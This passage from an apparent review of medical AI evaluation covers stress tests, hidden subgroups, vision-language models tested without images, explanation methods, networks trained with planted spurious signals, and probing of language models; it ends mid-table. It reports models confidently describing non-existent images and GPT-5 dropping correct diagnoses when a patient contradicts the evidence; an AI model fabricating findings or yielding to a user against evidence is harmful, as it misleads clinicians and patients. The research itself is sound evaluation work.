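Their most detailed experiment used a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from the records of 703,782 patients. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples in the morning and extra ones later from patients who need closer watching, so the time of a sample partly reflects how worried the staff are. The researchers moved test records to a different time of day and deleted blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. They then counted how often two models that differed only in their seed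 changed their decisions. These are the counts for early-morning records moved to the afternoon:

| Change in decision | Model 1 | Model 2 | Changed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk to not at risk | 1,400 | 1,206 | 423 |
| Not at risk to at risk | 394 | 764 | 103 |

Changes were rare. In test data with about 333,000 early-morning measurements of creatinine, the blood marker used for the diagnosis, 1,794 of model 1's decisions changed and 1,970 of model 2's did. Only 526 changed in both models, so most of the patients affected by one model's instability were not affected by the other's.

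The researchers also trained a model without the time of day as an input. It did slightly better on held-out data than any of the 15 models that had this input, so relying on the time of day had not helped. They could still recover the time of day from the new model's internal values with 85% accuracy, because other inputs revealed it.

A stress test result applies to a single trained model. If a developer retrains the model, even with the same code and data, the result may no longer hold.

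### Averages that hide a dangerous subgroup

A model can also fail on one group of patients while its average performance stays high. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied cases where the labels do not identify the group, so nobody can score the model on that group separately.

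The main example is pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. The researchers examined a network trained on a public collection of chest X-rays, which had an AUROC of 0.87 for the condition. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. The researchers then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they showed a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

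Four in five of the test cases had a drain, so the average mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, who could die if their doctors missed the condition.

A model can perform very well on average but worse on the cases where a doctor would most want help. A hip fracture network with an AUROC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, missing about four.

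Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find hidden groups. A specialist can list the groups in advance and label the test set for them, but this misses any group not listed. A specialist can look for patterns in the model's errors, as with the drains, but may overlook a rare one. A program can sort images into clusters by the network's internal values and compare the clusters' error rates. In the pneumothorax data, 84% of the images in a low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in a high-error cluster. The same method did not usefully separate the known groups in a set of bone X-rays.

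The problem remains open. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the records needed to define the important groups are often incomplete or missing. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), comparing patients by recorded attributes misses failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image. Clustering may miss them too, because training tends to make networks discard such properties from their internal values.

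### Medical questions without the image

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, and developers often measure them on multiple-choice medical questions. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on altered versions of such questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*.

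| Questions | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,141 from JAMA | Image removed | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| 743 from NEJM | Image removed | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 from NEJM that need the image | Image removed | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| The same 175, without images | Options reordered | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| The same 175, without images | All wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 37.7% | 20.0% |
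| 40 from NEJM | Image swapped for one that fits a different option | 83.3% | 51.7% |

The small drop on the JAMA questions mostly reflects a weakness in the questions, since a good reader can answer many of them from the text. The 175 NEJM questions are more informative because clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer them without the image. GPT-5 still scored nearly twice the 20% expected from guessing. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the wrong options, which suggests that it had been using clues in the options or had seen the questions in training. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer without the image, which is the safer behaviour.

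The evidence from reordering the answer options is weak. Reordering lowered GPT-5's score by ten questions out of 175 without the images and raised it by eight when they were present. The researchers think the increase was probably chance.

In the swap test, the model should have changed its answer to fit the new image, and GPT-5 did so 51.7% of the time. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of brittle associations between images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. The score is also well above chance, so the model was making some use of the images.

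*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, the models tested kept on average 70–80% of their scores without any images, though guessing would account for part of that. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This discredits the benchmark as a measure of vision, but it does not show that the other models cannot interpret images.

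When no image was supplied, the models confidently described one anyway in more than 60% of cases on average, which is a more direct safety concern. Gemini 3 Pro tended to diagnose disease from these non-existent images, including heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph of a mole failed to upload, the model could reply with a cancer diagnosis.

### Erasing only the lesion

Removing the whole image cannot show whether an answer depends on the lesion. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test on nine newer commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. They used software to paint over each lesion with plausible tissue. As a control, they painted over an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. They then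 asked the models the same yes/no question about each version, such as whether the image showed a polyp.

Their score is the share of erased images for which the model answers "absent" or refers the case to a person, minus the same share for the control images. The subtraction prevents a model from doing well merely by noticing that someone has edited the image:

| How the model answers | Lesion erased | Control edit | Score |
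|---|---|---|---|
| From the lesion | Absent | Present | 1 |
| From the wording of the question | Present | Present | 0 |
| From signs of editing | Absent | Absent | 0 |

The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They were right about 83–89% of the original images with lesions, but they still reported the lesion in 41–62% of the images from which it had been erased. They also reported a lesion in 9–31% of ordinary images without lesions. None reported a lesion in a blank grey image, so they were not answering from the question alone. They may have been relying on the surrounding anatomy.

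Another possible explanation is that the software left traces of the lesions behind. Specialists checked a sample of 36 edited images and judged the erasure successful in 20. Even on those 20, the models still reported the erased lesion 43% of the time, so poor erasure cannot account for most of the errors. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 32% to 56%.

### Rewording the case

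In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave 240 written cases to seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek. Each model received a case in plain clinical form and again with a complication, such as irrelevant detail, emotional language, events out of order or a patient who contradicts the evidence. The flip rate is the share of initially correct judgements that the model reverses when the complication is added.

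Contradiction caused the most trouble. GPT-5 reversed nine of its correct judgements, a flip rate of 27%, compared with 6% for DeepSeek. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, and GPT-5 dropped the diagnosis when the patient denied drinking. Shen and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable causes these reversals, but they did not compare models with and without that training. They did make that comparison for extra training on medical text, and a small Qwen model had a flip rate of 27% without it and 50% with it.

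Shen and colleagues warn that a low flip rate can be falsely reassuring, citing a compressed Qwen model that rarely reversed its judgements but extracted little information from the cases. Their example is not entirely convincing, because the model's answers about which problem was most urgent were accurate as well as stable. It was right in 39 of 40 plain cases and reversed only one of them.

### RISED and the choice of a pass mark

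Most of these studies report how far scores moved without saying how much movement is acceptable. Bellibatlu's RISED framework, published in May 2026, sets numerical limits that a model should meet before it enters a silent trial, in which it runs on live patients while staff cannot see its outputs. One of the rules concerns stability. The tester makes several changes that should not matter and calculates, for each one,

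flip rate = patients whose yes/no decision changes / all patients tested.

The average across the changes must be below 5%. To allow for chance, the model passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 5% and fails only if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes 5%, the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more patients.

Bellibatlu applied the rule to 2,000 simulated patients and a model with an AUROC of 0.961.

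| Change | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 5% | 9.8% |
| Random noise of 10% | 10.1% |
| Age raised by 5% | 2.5% |
| Age raised by 6% | 3.4% |
| Average | 6.4% |

The interval ran from 5.8% to 7.0%, entirely above the limit. Two other types of model, with AUROCs of 0.963 and 0.955, had average flip rates of 2.7% and 1.9% and passed. The rule therefore separated models that would have looked equivalent on a held-out test.

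Whether a model passes depends heavily on the changes chosen. With only the two age changes, the average would have been about 3% and the first model would have passed. These age changes arguably should affect the result, since raising an age of 80 by 5% gives 84, and an older patient's risk may really be higher. Bellibatlu recommends that hospitals use changes they expect in practice, such as a switch between units or diagnostic codes.

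A weak model can easily pass a stress test. On 99,492 real hospital stays of patients with diabetes, a readmission model with an AUROC of only 0.636 had a flip rate of 0.04%.

Under another RISED rule, moving the alarm threshold anywhere between 10% and 90% should reclassify no more than 10% of patients. The models failed this test in all four patient groups that Bellibatlu studied. Almost any model with graded risk estimates would fail, because a threshold of 10% is supposed to flag many more patients than one of 90%. When the threshold moved only slightly around 50%, the first model reclassified only about 2% of patients.

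Bellibatlu acknowledges that no study has linked the 5% limit to patient harm and lets users change it. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a paper mainly from Google, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) argue against universal limits and want clinical and development teams to set limits together according to the risks of each use. That seems right, since an unstable decision about surgery can do far more harm than one about a reminder letter.

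### Untested faults and artificial changes

Unlike a proof, a stress test covers only the changes that someone thought to make. Before the radiologist noticed the missing chest drains, nobody had a reason to test for them. Passing several tests is also only limited evidence that a model will pass the next one. When D'Amour and colleagues ran a dozen stress tests on 100 language models with similar held-out scores, results on different tests were usually only weakly related.

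Artificial changes can also be a poor substitute for real ones. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with erased lesions. In their main test it still reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions, far fewer than any of the commercial models. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited images, each pair from a single patient's colonoscopy, with a polyp in only one image. It scored 0.24 on the equivalent measure for real pairs, no better than the model it was built from, so the training had not made it better at telling whether a real polyp was there.

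After seeing this result, the researchers trained another version that also learned from unedited images. It scored 0.61 on real pairs from a hospital that had supplied no training data. But on a new set of edited images, it reported 22.0% of the erased lesions, compared with 8.3% for the original MedScope-4B. A developer who used only the edited images to choose between the two versions would have picked the one that did worse on real patients.

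## Whether explanations reveal a model's faults

Stress tests can miss faults that nobody has thought of, and explanation methods seem to offer a way to find them. A post-hoc explanation is a separate program's account of a trained model's output. If a model relies on a hospital's printed tag, the explanation should point to the tag even if nobody suspected this.

An explanation can reveal a model's faults only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes. An unfaithful explanation can still be convincing, for instance if it marks the spot where a doctor would have looked anyway.

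### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of an image said to have influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ, where *F* is the model's score for a disease and xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel. This is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Pixels with a high rate get a strong colour. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* notes that such maps do not distinguish pixels that support a diagnosis from pixels that count against it.

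Other methods modify the gradient. SmoothGrad averages it over many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals while working backwards through the network, which gives sharper pictures. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, often a black one, changes it into the real image in small steps, and adds up each pixel's effect along the way.

Grad-CAM uses the coarse grids of numbers in the network's later layers, each of which records how strongly a pattern appears in different parts of the image. It weights each grid by how strongly the disease score depends on it, adds the grids, drops the negative values and stretches the result over the image. If the grids have only 7 by 7 cells, the map can show only a rough region.

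All of these saliency maps show where in an image the model responded, but not what it responded to. A bright patch over a lung could mean that the model responded to an infection or to a tube lying across the lung. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* rated saliency maps the least effective explanations they saw, partly because the clinical relevance of a highlighted region was unclear.

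### SHAP and LIME on a two-feature score

SHAP and LIME are the usual methods for tables of patient data. According to *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, both work with any type of model because they estimate each feature's importance by running the model repeatedly.

Suppose a model uses two yes/no features, low blood pressure and raised lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen), to predict a patient's risk of deteriorating.

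| | Lactate normal | Lactate raised |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure normal | 5% | 20% |
| Blood pressure low | 15% | 50% |

A patient with both problems has a predicted risk of 50%, and a reference patient with neither has 5%. SHAP assigns each of the two features a share of the 45-point difference. It switches the features from the reference values to the patient's one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in predicted risk each feature makes.

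| Order | Blood pressure | Lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 50 − 15 = 35 |
| Lactate first | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| Average | 20 | 25 |

The two averages are the features' attributions, and they add up to 45. With ten features there would be more than 3.6 million orders, so programs usually approximate the average.

The result depends on the baseline. SHAP normally compares the patient with a sample of training patients rather than with one healthy person. If those patients were spread evenly over the four cells of the first table, their average risk would be 22.5%. The attributions would then be 12.5 points for blood pressure and 15 for lactate, even though the patient and the model are the same.

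If the patient's blood pressure returned to normal, the model's output would fall from 50% to 20%, a drop of 30 points. The attributions for blood pressure, 20 and 12.5, are correct by SHAP's definition, but neither measures this drop, which is what a doctor is likely to ask about.

LIME makes altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The weights in that sum are the explanation. If all four combinations count equally, the weights are 20 and 25, as in the first SHAP calculation. If LIME gives more importance to copies close to the patient, the weights move towards 30 and 35. The user has to choose how close a copy must be to count as close.

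### Concepts and training examples

Concept activation methods test a network for a concept that the user supplies. In the best-known version, TCAV, the user collects images that show the concept, such as a hospital tag, and images that do not. The program finds the direction that best separates the network's internal values for the two groups. For each image of a given class, it then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for that class. The TCAV score is the share of those images for which it would.

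Another approach ranks the training images. Influence functions estimate how the model's error on a test image would change if a particular training image had counted for slightly more or less. The user then checks whether the most influential images share anything suspicious.

### Whether a map depends on the model

If a network's parameters are replaced with random numbers, it can no longer recognise anything, so a saliency map that faithfully shows its reasoning should change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether maps do change by randomising the parameters all at once, cumulatively through the layers, or in one layer at a time, and comparing the maps before and after.

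The function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ illustrates the idea. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so any change to the parameters changes the explanation. A second test trains a new network on the training data with shuffled labels and checks whether its maps differ from the original network's.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that guided backpropagation and a sharpened variant of Grad-CAM were insensitive to the model's parameters and training data. The maps these methods produce may do little more than trace the edges in the picture, so they would look equally sensible for a good, bad or random model.

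*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains a single object, even a random network's map may highlight it, because there is little else to highlight. The researchers therefore built pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test on these pictures. This is a good reason not to reject a method over one failed test. Passing is also weak evidence, because a map can change when the model's parameters change and be wrong both before and after.

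*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2020) applied the parameter test to eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. Five methods failed on images for outlining pneumothorax, and two on images for detecting pneumonia. This difference fits the objection that the task matters. The researchers also checked whether the maps located the disease and whether they stayed similar after the network was retrained or its design changed. Every method failed at least one criterion.

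The requirement that maps stay similar after retraining is debatable. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with nearly equal scores can behave differently because of their random seeds. If two such networks rely on different parts of an X-ray, faithful maps of them should differ.

A more direct test changes the model's output and checks whether the saliency map changes too. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays in ways experts had difficulty spotting. They could lower a commercial prototype's AUROC by 8.6% without affecting its saliency map, so a radiologist who used the map to judge whether the prototype was working properly would have had no warning.

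### Whether a map marks the disease

Many studies compare saliency maps with outlines drawn by doctors. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven methods on ten findings, including collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lungs and medical devices. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists drew outlines for comparison. The researchers measured overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. They also measured the hit rate, the share of images in which the map's strongest point fell inside the reference outline.

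Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but on average its overlap was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. It did especially badly on small or complex shapes, though on two of the ten findings its overlap was significantly better than the radiologists'. The radiologists had the advantage of knowing which findings were present, but the researchers also left out images on which the model had missed the finding, which favoured Grad-CAM.

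The model detected devices such as tubes and pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.969, yet the strongest point on the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a poor match can occur either because the map misrepresents a model that relies on the device or because it correctly represents a model that relies on something else. Comparing the map with a doctor's outline cannot distinguish between these causes. A good match is also inconclusive, since an unfaithful map may mark the right place by chance.

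Scans made up of many slices are harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist judged 150 maps from each of two models without knowing which model each map came from. Grad-CAM made the maps for the first model, a conventional 3D network. The second model was a transformer, and its maps showed its attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step.

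| Scan | Grad-CAM, right slice | Grad-CAM, lesion core | Attention, right slice | Attention, lesion core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Chest CT | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Total | 37 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 136 of 150 | 57 of 150 |

The 3D network had an AUROC of 0.91 for breast cancer, so it was using informative features of the scans, but its maps gave almost no indication of which ones. The attention maps located lesions much better, though they still missed the core in 93 of 150 cases. Only one radiologist judged the maps, and the two sets came from different models, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement is due to the explanation method. It also did not test whether the high-attention regions determined the diagnosis.

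Saliency maps can disagree with one another and with doctors. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, applied nine methods to twenty networks that detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Doctors look for an enlarged cup, a hollow in the centre of the optic disc. The maps varied considerably and often gave most weight to the background or the sides of the disc. The researchers conclude that even the areas marked as most important can be very unintuitive.

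Some developers avoid using a separate explanation method. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies chest X-rays patch by patch, so its explanatory map comes from the classification itself. Its developers compare it with Grad-CAM on the outlines that Saporta and colleagues released.

### An impossibility theorem

In the blood pressure example, SHAP's numbers differed from the effect of changing the feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this gap can be as wide as possible. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

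- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a plain sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would have had alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or stays flat when one feature of a patient increases slightly. The user sees the attributions and applies some rule to them. Sensitivity here is the rule's chance of detecting a rise, and specificity its chance of recognising a flat response, each measured for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that for any such rule,

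specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss already reaches that limit. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours the user wants to tell apart.

If a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the patient's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk. Two models that predict heart rhythm problems from blood potassium could both give a patient a risk of 10% and have an average risk of 10% over the training patients. Both attributions would then be zero, even if one model's predicted risk is flat around the patient's potassium level and the other's rises steeply there. Changing a model's predictions at distant potassium levels can shift the average, and therefore the attribution, without changing its predictions near this patient's level. Bilodeau and colleagues use this freedom in their proof to construct a model with any chosen combination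 of local behaviour and attribution.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the patient's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear models are not, and for them the attributions are reliable. The theorem also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which correctly identifies the effect of a sufficiently small change.

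The theorem concerns the worst case, so its practical importance depends on whether models trained on real patients resemble the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues tested explanation methods on models trained on five tabular and three image datasets, none of them medical. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The image tests were severe because they treated single pixels as features, whereas someone reading a saliency map looks at whole regions.

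Medical researchers have relied on the kind of inference that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. That may be true, but a Shapley value near zero does not guarantee it.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for very simple functions with correlated features, such as neighbouring pixels. It also proves a positive result for methods that assign importance to groups of features instead of single ones.

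*Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* (Chang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) compares SHAP's explanations with a regression model whose coefficients show exactly how it combines its inputs. The model predicts readmission or death within 30 days of leaving hospital. SHAP's explanations were inconsistent with the coefficients. Some disagreement is expected, because a coefficient measures the effect of changing an input and a SHAP value measures a departure from a baseline, but anyone who mistakes the SHAP value for the effect will still be misled.

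Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to change the feature and run the model again, which amounts to a stress test. Suppose the output can change no faster than *L* times the change in the feature, the tester tries *n* random values within a range of width δ, and the smallest change in output that matters is ε. The test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real dependence is at least

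1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each try has a 40% chance of success, and five tries have a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features may act together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers estimate about 20,000 runs for a 90% chance. The tester also needs a value for L, which is rarely known for a clinical network.

### Models with a planted fault

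The most direct way to test whether explanations expose a model's faults is to build faulty models. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using photographs of dogs, knee X-rays, and hand X-rays, from which a network estimates the maturity of a child's bones. To create each fault, they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. For instance, they added a tag reading "MGH" to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

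They then had to confirm that each model relied on its signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the chosen class, added the signal and calculated

spurious score = images that the model now assigns to the chosen class / all images tested.

If the tag moves 90 of 100 such X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. Computing this score is a stress test, and it identified the faulty models before the researchers had tried any explanation method, but only because they knew which signal to add.

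Their three measures compare explanations from faulty and normal models.

- Known-signal detection compares a faulty model's explanation of an image containing the signal with an ideal one that marks only the signal. A high similarity is good.
- Cause for concern compares the faulty and normal models' explanations of ordinary images. A high similarity is bad, because a user who has never seen the signal would notice nothing wrong.
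- False alarm compares the two models' explanations of images that contain the signal. A high similarity is again bad, because the normal model would look faulty. A variant compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal map of the signal.

For saliency maps, the researchers used a similarity index on which 1 means identical, values of 0.5 to 0.7 mean moderately similar and values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weakly similar. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays:

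| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps marked the tag when a faulty model relied on it, but they also tended to mark it when a normal model ignored it, so a marked tag is poor evidence that the model uses it. For the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient map was closer to the ideal map of the tag (0.76) than the faulty model's was (0.71).

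The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Values around 0.37 mean the two models' maps of ordinary X-rays differed substantially. But two normal models trained from different random seeds may also produce different maps, and a user with only one model has nothing to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps did not reveal an unknown tag or stripe. All the methods performed poorly on the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. A blur has no distinctive shape for a map to highlight, and the same could be true of the scanner differences that let Zech and colleagues' networks distinguish one department's X-rays from another's.

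TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms, but it did poorly on the blur. When the researchers supplied only ordinary medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the faulty and normal models. Ranking the training images had a similar limitation. Given a test image with a tag, the method ranked more tagged training images near the top for a faulty model, but the user had to know to choose a tagged test image.

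The researchers also asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a model that recognises dog breeds. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group knew that the model might rely on a spurious signal, and the other did not. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
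|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Explanations also lowered the ratings from people without a warning, who gave the faulty model a 3 when they saw SmoothGrad or TCAV and a 4 when they saw no explanation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and such mild doubt may not stop a hospital from installing a model. The participants were not assessing medical images, so we can't tell from the study how radiologists would have done. The section "Clinicians shown explanations, and the dispute over needing them" covers experiments with doctors.

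### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of this result, arguing that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. They demonstrate this with artificial heat maps. An ideal set, which marked the planted stripe whenever the model used it, scored 1.000 for known-signal detection, and a set of pure noise scored 0.965, so the measure barely distinguished the two.

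Their replacement tests whether a computer can identify faulty models from the explanations. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on simple pictures of shapes. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Planted signal | Heat maps | Influential training images | Concepts |
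|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |

The explanations therefore contained information about the fault, some of it even when the picture did not show the signal. The classifier identified the faulty networks 90.1% of the time from heat maps for pictures of the affected class without the stripe. Cardozo and colleagues add that people often cannot see this information, which would explain why users in the earlier study did so poorly.

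It is unclear how a hospital could use the result. The classifier learned from 140 networks already labelled faulty or normal, and the researchers had planted the same signal in all the faulty ones. A hospital usually has one network and no list of its possible faults. A hospital that knew a fault well enough to build 70 examples of it could test for that fault directly. The experiment would be more relevant if a classifier trained on some kinds of fault could recognise others, preferably in medical images.

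### How saliency maps helped expose COVID-19 shortcuts

The best case for explanations comes from a study that also used other methods. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network. As in the earlier work, the COVID-19 images and the negative images came from different sources. The former came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken largely from scientific publications, and the latter came from the NIH. The network could therefore use any difference between the sources as a shortcut.

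The first sign of a problem was that the network lost half its predictive performance in external validation on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The researchers then made saliency maps with a method related to Integrated Gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but frequently highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders.

They also trained a second system to make negative X-rays resemble the positive collection, and the reverse. It changed the appearance of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and altered the borders. These changes showed which differences a network could exploit. The COVID-19 network reliably changed its answer for the altered images, so it was responding to at least some of those differences.

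Next, the researchers tested individual features they suspected the network relied on. They swapped the markers between an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient and one of a patient without the disease. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds for the negative image more than the marker did, and none lowered them as much for the positive image. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 collection, also raised the odds sharply.

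DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics, but their evidence supports a more modest role. The markers were already an obvious feature to test, since Zech and colleagues had found that networks could use them to identify a hospital. The position of the shoulders was less obvious, and the maps helped by showing that it was worth testing. The maps alone could not prove that the network relied on either feature. DeGrave and colleagues proved this in both cases by altering the image and measuring the output.

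The researchers' stronger argument for looking beyond external validation is that some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. In both collections, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex to predict the disease and still score well on outside data. A saliency map might not expose that shortcut either, because signs of a patient's sex appear in many parts of a chest X-ray, including parts a doctor would expect the network to use.

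## Reading a language model's internals and stated reasoning

Saliency maps and SHAP relate a model's output to its input. A tester can also measure a language model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and read the reasoning it writes before answering.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Researchers work with these numbers in several ways:

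- A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact about the input, such as whether a message describes an emergency, from the activations.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a mixture of thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that each matches a recognisable concept.
- Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, in order to change its output.

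The simplest form of steering adds α*v* to the activations *h*, where α sets the strength and *v* is often the difference between the average activations of two groups of cases. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain some information, while steering can test whether the model's answer depends on that information.

### An attempt to repair missed hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information inside a model could be used to correct its mistakes. The study gave two models 400 short patient cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had judged that 144 did. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, flagged 65 of these (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases. A probe of its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

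The researchers then tried to make the models flag the hazards they had missed. The other model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, which a user can turn up or down. For Qwen, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and fixed its 20 most hazard-related features at the levels typical of detected hazards. They also added the average difference in activations between detected and missed hazards to Qwen's activations, at layer 22 in "activation patching" and at layer 23 in "truthfulness vector" steering. These two methods are nearly identical despite their different names. The table gives the best main result for each method.

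| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 fixed, 29 lost |
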